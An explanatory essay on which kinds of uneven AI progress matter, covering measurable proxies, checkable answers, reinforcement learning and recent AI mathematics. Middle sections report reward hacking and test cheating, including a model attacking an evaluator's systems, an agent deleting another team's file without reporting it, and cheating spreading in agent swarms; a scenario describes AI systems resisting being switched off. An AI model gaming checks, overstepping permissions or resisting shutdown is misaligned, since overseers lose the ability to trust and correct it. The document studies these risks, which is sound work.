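# The axes along which AI capabilities advance unevenly

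## The question of which uneven progress matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. People hand over the work that AI does well, while the rest stays as slow and expensive as before. Several writers argue that one such imbalance will shape the long-term future, but they disagree about which. Some point to goals that are easy to measure, others to cyberattacks, persuasion or the speed of AI research.

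Mathematics is one area where AI is strong. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

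An explanation that mathematicians can follow is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still rests on thirteen unproved statements. It is hard to say how much of this gap reflects the model's abilities, because Alpöge did not try to publish a readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted letting the paper run long partly as a joke ("I find big number extremely hilarious").

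The contrast is clearer between ordinary office work and inventing new training techniques. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and the two best models averaged 65% on the marking scheme. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a separate Epoch test, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

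### Axes, differential progress and jaggedness

An axis is a dimension, such as task length, where AI may progress faster at one end than at the other.

Differential progress is progress that is faster in one area than in another, whether by accident or by design. A post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis uses the phrase more narrowly, for a policy of giving priority to developments that reduce risk. It traces this use to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 recommended "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, for example vaccines ahead of biological weapons. The broader sense is more useful for asking where AI is heading, since many imbalances arise without anyone choosing them.

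Jaggedness is a profile of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from the human one. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace the term to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which the difficulty that people saw in a task was no guide to whether AI could do it. The comparison with humans is an essential part of the definition. People are also better at some things than at others, and a model with the human pattern of peaks and valleys would count as smooth even if it were worse than people at everything. Long tasks, for instance, are harder than short ones for everybody. They make AI jagged only if its performance falls off faster with length than a person's does. (Morris and colleagues also propose an index that reduces jaggedness to one number.)

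In a common example of jaggedness from 2025, a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). More recent failures are harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless, the second was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model identified neither problem until he complained. It then fixed each one in minutes. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model's judgement, his own instructions or a difference in taste.

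Jaggedness is how uneven a model's abilities are at one date, while differential progress is how much faster some abilities improve than others. Even a very jagged model may come from a line of models whose weakest abilities are improving fastest, in which case the gap between strong and weak abilities is closing.

### How developers train a model

Most explanations of uneven progress are based on how developers train large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and its competitors. Training has two main stages.

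In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a very large body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. For each prediction, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this over an enormous number of tokens.

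*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates the method on a small scale with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solved puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The first 16 symbols describe the starting board, the next ones identify the tiles to move, and a full stop marks the end. A model that guesses the next symbol is therefore guessing the next move. Bhatia gives the model example solutions but not the rules, so what it learns depends on which examples it gets.

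The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used a simple version of this. Stanford HAI describes the method as comparing groups of outputs against fixed rules, without labelled data or a second model to act as critic. Suppose the model writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem and an automatic check accepts three. Accepted answers score 1 and rejected ones score 0, so the average is 3/8. Each accepted answer is 5/8 above the average and each rejected one is 3/8 below it. Training rescales these differences by the spread of the group's scores, then raises the probability of the accepted answers and lowers that of the others. If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average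 and the problem has no effect on training.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses an automatic check to decide what to reward. It suits arithmetic, code and proofs in Lean. Essays and advice have no such check, so developers use human ratings or a second model that imitates them. These are slower or less reliable, and a model can learn to get high ratings without doing the job well.

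Unevenness can therefore enter at either stage, because the available text covers some subjects in depth and others hardly at all, and some kinds of work are much easier to score than others. Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different pretraining data may smooth a model's profile, while reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards may make it more jagged by pushing the model towards specific goals. They did not test this.

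### Why privilege this axis?

The best-known argument about a single axis is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part, Christiano warns of a slow catastrophe as machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure. Grue_Slinky raised three objections in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), without treating any of them as decisive. In the third, Grue_Slinky asks why anyone should "privilege this axis".

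Grue_Slinky accepts that machine learning, if it keeps advancing, will cause substantial differential progress, but the kind is in dispute. Deep learning, the family of methods that includes language models, had several known weaknesses in 2019. It needed tasks with easily measured performance and a massive digital dataset, or a way to generate one, such as having a program play a game against itself. It also seemed relatively weak at learning cause and effect. Each weakness defines an axis, and Grue_Slinky suspects that one could write a story for each in which AI is very capable in general but bad at this one thing, and harmful as a result.

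Such stories are easy to invent for the dataset axis. A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is simple to measure, but economists have at most a few hundred data points for it, far too few for deep learning. Grue_Slinky infers that AI might advance microeconomics, the study of individual markets, faster than macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. One could extend this to a story in which firms learn to set every price to their own advantage while governments remain as bad as ever at foreseeing recessions. In a similar story about weak causal reasoning, a health service might rely on a system that accurately predicts which patients will recover, and then pay for treatments that healthier patients merely happen to receive.

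Grue_Slinky also doubts that ease of measurement is a natural category, because even a broad reading leaves out other weaknesses that seem important, and even a narrow reading is too broad to direct attention to a specific way things could go wrong.

The measurability story may still be true, but the objection shows that plausible stories of harm are easy to construct, so having one is not enough to show that one axis matters more than the others. Anyone who singles out measurability, or any other axis, needs a further reason. One early reply to the post offered such a reason for measurability, claiming that the other gaps will close and this one will not.

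### A catalogue of axes

Writers have proposed many more axes than the three in Grue_Slinky's list. Task axes depend on a property of the task, such as its length or how easily someone can check the result, while use axes depend on what people use a capability for, such as attack or defence. The third column of the table gives the end of each task axis where writers generally expect AI to be stronger. For use axes, the order of the ends does not show where they expect AI to be stronger.

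| Axis | Kind | One end, with an example | The other end, with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurability of the goal | Task | Easy to measure: increase clicks on a news site | Hard to measure: leave the site's readers better informed |
| Checkability of the answer | Task | Quick, reliable check: prove a theorem in Lean | No agreed check: choose a research direction |
| Amount of data | Task | Large dataset: set a price from millions of past sales | Small dataset: forecast a recession from a few hundred GDP figures |
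| Causal reasoning | Task | Correlations are enough: predict which patients will return to hospital | Causes matter: predict what a new treatment would change |
| Physical contact | Task | Digital: write software for a warehouse | Physical: tidy an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Familiarity | Task | Familiar: solve a standard exam problem | Unfamiliar: master a new board game by playing it |
| Length | Task | Short: fix a small software bug | Long: develop a software product over several months |
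| Working conditions | Task | Tidy: do a job with complete written instructions | Messy: do the same job with files missing and a client who keeps changing the brief |
| Persuasion and truth | Use | Persuasion: write an advertisement that wins votes | Truth: work out whether the advertisement's claims are correct |
| Attack and defence | Use | Attack: break into a company's network | Defence: find and repair the network's weaknesses |
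| AI research and safety research | Use | AI research: make a model more capable | Safety research: establish whether a model will behave as well in use as in tests |
| Technology and philosophy | Use | Technology: design a faster chip | Philosophy: decide what people owe to digital minds |

A single task can fall on several of these axes at once. Breaking into a network is an attack, but it is also digital work with a result that is easy to check. Uneven progress across types of task may therefore help cause uneven progress across uses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If Yudkowsky is right, and if safety research and philosophy offer fewer definite tests, then progress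 on building AI will outpace progress on making it safe or deciding what to do with it.

The Epoch experiment on invention is a reason for some caution here. One can test a new training technique by running it and measuring how much the model improves. The models in the experiment could run such tests but still achieved only 15% of the human gain. This may be because each trial of a training technique takes far more computing time than checking an arithmetic answer. The experiment predates the Riemann proof by six weeks and covers only one technique.

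### Four tests for an axis

Grue_Slinky's demand for a reason can be split into four questions: how large is the gap, will it last, what is at stake if it does, and can anyone change it?

The size of a gap is the distance between AI's performance at the two ends of an axis, relative to the human pattern. An axis on which AI reaches expert level at one end a month before the other deserves less attention than one where the delay is twenty years. This distance is hard to measure because the weak end tends to have the fewest good tests. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, often include only tasks that are easy to grade. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a survey for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities at the strong end have also become harder to measure.

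A large gap may still be temporary. In the spring of 2026, even the best models had trouble winning Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Six months later, the best models won more than nine in ten runs at its base difficulty, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. An argument about the long-term future needs a weakness that more data, computing power and engineering would not soon remove. Mollick offers a candidate in an earlier essay, *The Shape of AI*, where he writes that language models do not learn new tasks permanently and that this may be harder to fix than researchers expect.

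A gap between AI capabilities can be large and long-lasting without mattering much. If AI never learned to read analogue clocks, for example, almost nobody would be worse off. A gap matters more when AI is weak at work that people rely on to notice or correct mistakes made in areas where it is strong, and more still when those mistakes are irreversible.

The last test is whether anyone can change the gap. Bostrom thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. A gap that nobody can change may still be worth preparing for, though it gives funders and governments less to do. Whether a gap can be changed depends largely on its cause. A funder can correct a shortage of vaccine researchers by paying for more of them, but more money won't make it possible to check a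 fifty-year forecast sooner.

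## Goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not

A goal is measurable when an easily collected signal, such as clicks or reported crimes, shows whether someone has achieved it. Many of the things people care about most have no such signal, so people use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. Part I of *What failure looks like* discusses what happens if machine learning makes people much better at optimizing proxies but only slightly better at getting what the proxies stand for.

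### From trial and error to lost influence

Christiano distinguishes goals that can be pursued by quick trial and error from goals that can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, but no series of quick trials will show whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano sees the same contrast between reported life satisfaction and a good life, and between wealth on paper and real control over resources. A survey can record how satisfied people feel this week, but judging whether they are living well requires understanding what a good life is.

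Institutions already favour measurable goals. Machine learning widens the gap between these and goals that are hard to measure, because it can search through far more strategies than people could try, as long as a score can rank them. Competition then spreads the results because, as Christiano later explained to critics, organisations with measurable goals tend to be more successful and so control a growing share of resources. Human thought and discussion are now almost the only things that steer the future on purpose, but they would lose influence relative to machine learning systems even if people reasoned as well as ever.

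The proxies also get worse as the systems get better at raising them. A profit target that once rewarded companies for making good products ends up rewarding them for manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while, people notice and respond with better proxies or bans on particular abuses. But the economy eventually becomes too complicated for people to fix by reasoning about it, so they leave the fixes to systems that also use trial and error to pursue a measurable target. A country that refuses to go along falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really do get richer for some time.

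A proxy can work well for years and then fail. Suppose, for example, a town has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them, so the police record 600. The council tells the police to bring the recorded number down.

| Option | Cost | Actual crimes | Share reported | Reported crimes | Cost per report avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | £0 | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | – |
| Better street lighting | £1,000,000 | 950 | 60% | 570 | £33,333 |
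| More patrols | £1,000,000 | 900 | 60% | 540 | £16,667 |
| Longer forms, fewer front desks | £100,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | £333 |

As long as the police consider only lighting and patrols, the proxy leads them to the right choice, because patrols reduce both reported and actual crime more than lighting does. The proxy fails once they also consider discouraging victims from coming forward, which costs a fiftieth as much as patrols for each report avoided and prevents no crime. Reported crime is the number of crimes multiplied by the share that victims report, so a program that minimises it will reduce whichever factor is cheaper to reduce. A police chief might reject the longer forms out of conscience, or never think of them, but a system that ranks thousands of options by their effect on the figures would put them at the top.

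The council could respond by asking a sample of households whether they had suffered a crime. Longer forms would then achieve nothing, but the easiest option might become influencing which households answer, and the council would need yet another measure.

Police forces gamed their statistics long before they had AI. US police departments track crime and police activity with a system called CompStat, whose figures affect officers' promotion and pay. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) reports, based only on a podcast, that in one year recorded crime in New York City was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If both figures are right, the share of crimes that were recorded fell to a third of its earlier level.

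### Dantzig's diet

Grue_Slinky's first objection in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* is that people can stop using a proxy if they can see that it has failed. The example is the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the cheapest or best combination that satisfies a set of limits. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

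Grue_Slinky thinks that people try most new methods on everything, quickly stop using them where the answers are useless, and rarely do large-scale harm in the process. For example, people kept valuing love, honour and justice, although someone in 1950 might have worried that computers would make people forget about them because no one could reduce these values to arithmetic.

One early reply was that Christiano's scenario applies only once AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has no real precedent. Another was that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he could ignore. Modern systems often have to act in the world before anyone can find out what they will do, and their mistakes are subtler.

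The two cases also differ in who can see the failure. Anyone can tell without a second measurement that 500 gallons of vinegar is a bad diet, and Dantzig, who would have suffered from it, could also call it off. A council that sees reported crime fall by half has good reason to be pleased. The victims who gave up on a form know that some crimes went unreported, but they don't appear in the figures.

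### Feedback for training and feedback for deployment

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had a different doubt, which he and Christiano debated at length online. An AI system would need broad understanding to hide police failures from a whole country, because it would have to anticipate surveys, journalists and courts. Ngo argued that a system with that much understanding should also be able to follow a vague instruction such as "make people safer", and asked why it would try to lower the crime figures instead.

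Christiano replied that he had never meant simple or narrow systems. A comment on his post, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow"*, explains that the systems in Part I may fully understand what people want, but training has made them aim for high scores instead. Human ratings don't obviously solve this, since a model can aim to please the raters.

Developers use training feedback to adjust a model and deployment feedback to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Training feedback must be cheap enough to collect a great many times. Developers need deployment feedback far less often, so they can spend much more on collecting it each time. For an AI system used in policing, training feedback might be the number of reports in a simulated week, and deployment feedback might be a year-long audit with interviews in thousands of homes.

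Ngo expected deployment feedback to expose most failures. A model not trained on the audit has had no practice at fooling it, and thousands of researchers might spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. Keeping the models that did well in audits could in principle favour those that fool auditors, but this selection would be weak because each round takes so long. He concluded that a model that did well on both kinds of feedback had probably learned to follow instructions. The alternative was that it was deliberately deceiving its developers, which he regarded as a separate and more familiar worry.

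Christiano expected the two kinds of feedback to be much more alike. Developers want models that pass the audit, so they will design training to produce them, and he thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans to train on. If training can already handle tasks lasting from one second to one month, a factor of about 2.6 million, extending it to two years adds only another factor of 24. He thought that what people really want is a different kind of thing, which nobody can define cleanly.

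A police system that tries to reduce crime and one that tries to do whatever evaluators would rate highly could both do well in training and pass an audit. If they behave differently only where no evaluator will look, developers cannot use the audit to find out which one they have built. If Christiano is right, more expensive audits will leave fewer such places but will not eliminate the problem.

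Much therefore depends on which aim a model is more likely to learn. Ngo thought following instructions had an early advantage, because a model works with instructions throughout training but may have no concept of an evaluator early on. Christiano answered that models were already responding to quirks in the way people rated them. Neither was certain. Christiano thought developers who really tried had a chance of at least 25% or 50%, and at most 50% or 75%, of getting the good result. Ngo was more sympathetic to the argument by the end of the exchange.

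### Evidence that models pursue the proxy

Grue_Slinky's second objection was that nobody could see any of this happening. Companies had deployed a lot of machine learning by 2019, and a slow catastrophe ought to show early signs. Defenders of the argument pointed to biased classifiers, arguing that developers cannot measure fairness. They also cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that social media algorithms make people's politics more extreme because extreme users click more predictably. Russell's example is the closest of the early ones to Christiano's story, but he explains how the harm could happen without measuring whether it did.

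Better evidence came from experiments on language models. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how a proxy becomes less reliable as it is optimized harder. They used a large model in place of a human judge and trained smaller reward models to imitate its ratings. They then had a language model write many answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model rated highest. As the number of answers grew, the reward model's rating of the chosen answer kept rising, but the large model's rating rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

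If *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the ones the language model would normally give, the change in the judge's rating is close to *d*(α − β*d*), where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The rating peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting level by *d* = α/β. The proxy was more reliable under selection when the reward model was larger or trained on more ratings. Since the judge was also a model, the experiment does not show where human ratings would peak.

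Recent models exploit loopholes that their developers did not plan for, getting high scores without doing the task properly. This is usually called reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, sometimes by searching the scoring program's memory for the right answer.

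The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the same behaviour in hacking exercises, where a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Each exercise has rules about which methods are allowed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model sometimes broke these rules, for instance by looking up solutions on the internet or attacking the test software. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because an AI monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some.

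In one case, AISI had mistakenly set up an exercise that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some had written that an action might be cheating before taking it anyway.

This is some evidence against Ngo's view that models will learn to follow instructions, since AISI's rules were explicit. It fits better with his view that labor-intensive checks can find what quicker ones miss. AISI's staff manually read transcripts, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has affected their published results.

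Users describe similar behaviour outside tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 217 of them about reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

So lack of evidence is a much weaker objection than it was in 2019, at least for individual models. There is still little direct evidence for the larger claim that people are losing control of society's direction to the pursuit of measurable goals.

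### What the spread between models means

Models cheat at very different rates, which suggests that cheating may not be an unavoidable result of training on scores. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

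Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than tampering with a score. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This freed the space, so the agent had succeeded by the most obvious measure.

The spread is good evidence that developers can reduce this kind of behaviour. The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that those companies' training methods make a difference. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and also concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Neither set of results shows which methods work. AISI adds that people had been reporting the behaviour for more than a year, so training it away reliably may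 not be easy.

Agents that rarely cheat when working alone may cheat more often in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did so when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not.

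Any such test can also count only the cheating that researchers know how to recognise. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but its ranking still makes a low cheating rate a measurable goal that developers now have a commercial reason to pursue. That incentive helps with deleted files, because someone can check whether a file is gone. It helps less with the goals that worried Christiano most. A system that keeps people satisfied at the expense of living well could have a cheating rate of zero, because it breaks no rule and damages no file.

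### How such a world could become permanent

Even if developers never solve the problem in training, people might be able to recognise the harm and replace the systems responsible. Clarke gives five reasons why they might fail to do so in time:

1. Whoever stops first loses out. A police chief who gives up a biased crime-prediction program may see reported crime rise and miss the next promotion, even if every department would be better off without such programs.
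2. People who profit from the systems defend them. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying the US government while regulators were trying to bring in new rules in 2019.
3. It is unclear whether anything is wrong. National income, health statistics and reported satisfaction all look excellent, because the systems are working to raise them, while critics have only a vague sense that the world could be better.
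4. Society comes to depend on the systems. Once AI does most of the work of doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools close, and there are too few trained people to take the work back.
5. The systems resist. Switching off a program that raises the public's sense of security would lower the score it pursues, so a capable program would act to prevent that, perhaps by dividing its opponents or cutting the budget for alternatives.

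In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the last stage to handing work over to 100 billion employees. By then, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would oppose reversing the change.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools, and each tribe had good reason to, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British were well established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. By 1872 they had a large say in the future of a country where only Māori had lived a century earlier.

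The parallel shows that a people can lose control through a series of choices that each seemed sensible. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because Clarke looked for cases that fit and left the search for counterexamples to later work. Clarke calls the historical evidence far from decisive.

Ngo expected people to resist more. Governments already regulate finance, healthcare and education heavily to prevent much smaller harms, and the biggest technology companies have enough cash to resist pressure from competitors. He also expected a disaster on this scale to create unprecedented support for stopping it. But people would first have to agree that a disaster was under way, and Clarke's third mechanism is a reason to doubt they would. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the main reasons to expect permanence were people's dependence on the systems and the systems' own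 resistance, and that the other three mattered less.

It is also unclear how bad such a world would be. Clarke considers possibilities ranging from the slow extinction of humanity to fairly good lives in a civilisation that never reaches its potential. Clarke believes that Christiano had in mind a world better than today's, in which people still have some influence over the future but their values are only one of many forces shaping it.

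## Answers that are easy to check and answers that are not

Measuring whether people are reaching a goal is different from checking whether one answer is right before anyone acts on it. Christiano's argument is about measurement, and the danger in it is that AI becomes very good at pursuing the wrong thing. Checking matters because developers can train a model on millions of answers if a program can mark them, but AI may stay weak at work that only experts can mark.

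A goal can be easy to measure even when proposed answers are hard to check. Suppose a health ministry wants to lower the country's average blood pressure. Nurses can easily measure blood pressure, but if a model proposes a new national diet, nobody can tell from the proposal whether it will work. In mathematics, answers are often easy to check but the goal is hard to measure. A computer can check any proof written in Lean, but mathematicians also want to understand why theorems are true, and there is no easy way to measure that.

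| | Answers are easy to check | Answers are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal is easy to measure | Cut a data centre's electricity bill by speeding up its slowest program | Lower a country's average blood pressure by changing what people eat |
| Goal is hard to measure | Deepen people's understanding of prime numbers by proving theorems | Make AI safer by choosing what to research |

### How a check trains a model

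Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards repeats four steps: the model samples several answers to one problem, a program checks them, each answer gets a reward, and an update makes the better ones more likely. The program may compare a final answer with an answer key, run code against tests, or use Lean to check a proof.

In the version that DeepSeek used for R1, the size of the update depends on each answer's advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is the answer's score and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group's scores. If three of eight answers are accepted, each accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. The update makes every token of an answer more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on the size of the change stops one unrepresentative group from distorting the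 model.

Nobody has to show the model a good solution, so it can learn methods that its developers don't know. But the reward applies to the answer as a whole, so if a model makes two mistakes that cancel out, training makes both more likely.

The model must also succeed some of the time, because it learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. If it solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is 99% when *p* is one half, 8% when *p* is one in a hundred, and less than 1% when *p* is one in a thousand. Even a perfect check is therefore little use on a problem far beyond the model's ability, and developers need easier problems for it to practise on.

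Checks are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a check accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the errors are random, right answers still get more reward on average, so training is slower but still makes right answers more common. But if the check accepts 95% of wrong answers that have a confident tone and a neat layout, those answers get more reward than right ones, and training will make them more common.

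The blog post *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes two situations where this kind of training works. Some problems come with a way to check the answer, such as a programming task with tests. Others can be checked only with privileged information, such as the answer key to a mathematics competition. Developers can train a model on both kinds, but after release the model won't have the answer key to a new competition problem. The post suggests that a model could compensate by creating its own checks for parts of a problem as it works.

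### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions that make a task verifiable.

One of Wei's examples meets all of them. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, made progress on it. In another example, checking takes far longer than answering. Anyone can propose a new diet in a few words ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

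| Wei's condition | Packing 11 hexagons | Recommending a diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Yes: the smaller outer hexagon is better | Partly: people differ on how much enjoyment to give up for health |
| A check takes seconds | Yes: a program tests for overlaps | No: a trial takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes: on as many computers as one likes | Barely: each trial needs its own volunteers |
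| The check closely tracks quality | Yes: the size of the hexagon is the thing wanted | Poorly: volunteers stray from the diet and differ in other habits |
| Solutions can be ranked | Yes: by the length of a side | Yes: by average blood pressure, for instance |

The diet does well on ranking and badly on almost everything else. A developer could not run the four training steps on it, even with unlimited computing power, because one round would take years.

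Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He adds that a benchmark failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because if researchers mostly build tests that are easy to verify, AI's successes will mostly be on such tests, whatever the real cause. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, similarly criticises forecasts based on benchmarks, arguing that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work.

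The law is also hard to refute, because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. If AI fails at a checkable task, a defender can say that the task was impossible or that AI will solve it later. Wei does make one claim with a rough date, that within the next few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

Famous conjectures are a harder case than hexagons because they fail the last condition. Lean rejects an almost complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis just as it rejects nonsense, so a model that practised only on that problem would get no reward until it had a complete proof. Wei's solution is to average pass-or-fail results over many problems. A model can then learn from thousands of theorems that it sometimes proves, but its developers are relying on that skill to carry over to a conjecture it has never proved.

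### Open problems in mathematics

That reliance has paid off in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of the subject. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved 63% of them fully and special cases of another 27%. The 372 problems include 90 from an AI-made ranking of the 500 most important in mathematics. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

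About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement means the same as the original problem. A person has to judge that, and nobody had yet confirmed it for the release. Reading a statement does, however, take much less work than reading the proof.

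AI is also making more of mathematics checkable. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to be slow work for specialists, but models can now do much of it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered this change in November 2026.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open mathematics problems within a few months. djbinder considers this unprecedented in the history of science and says it has left most mathematicians shocked and disoriented.

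Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, so AI's strength extends to long general arguments, where the check comes only at the end. Counterexamples are easier to check because a single number can disprove a claim about all numbers, and a program can often test each candidate in an instant.

Most of the problems were still hard to solve, even though their answers were easy to check. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced some result for about 9% of them.

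### Work that needs judgement

Judgement tasks have no quick, agreed test of success. METR included some in its November 2026 survey, alongside tasks that a program can mark. Kinniment and colleagues report rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research.

In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers marked the designs. Such designs are hard to check because a test can look sensible on paper and still be too easy or measure the wrong skill. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two results that are hard to reconcile. METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful, but METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Perhaps a design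 can be competent without METR wanting to use it. Either way, models are much weaker at this task than at coding, and they have improved within a year.

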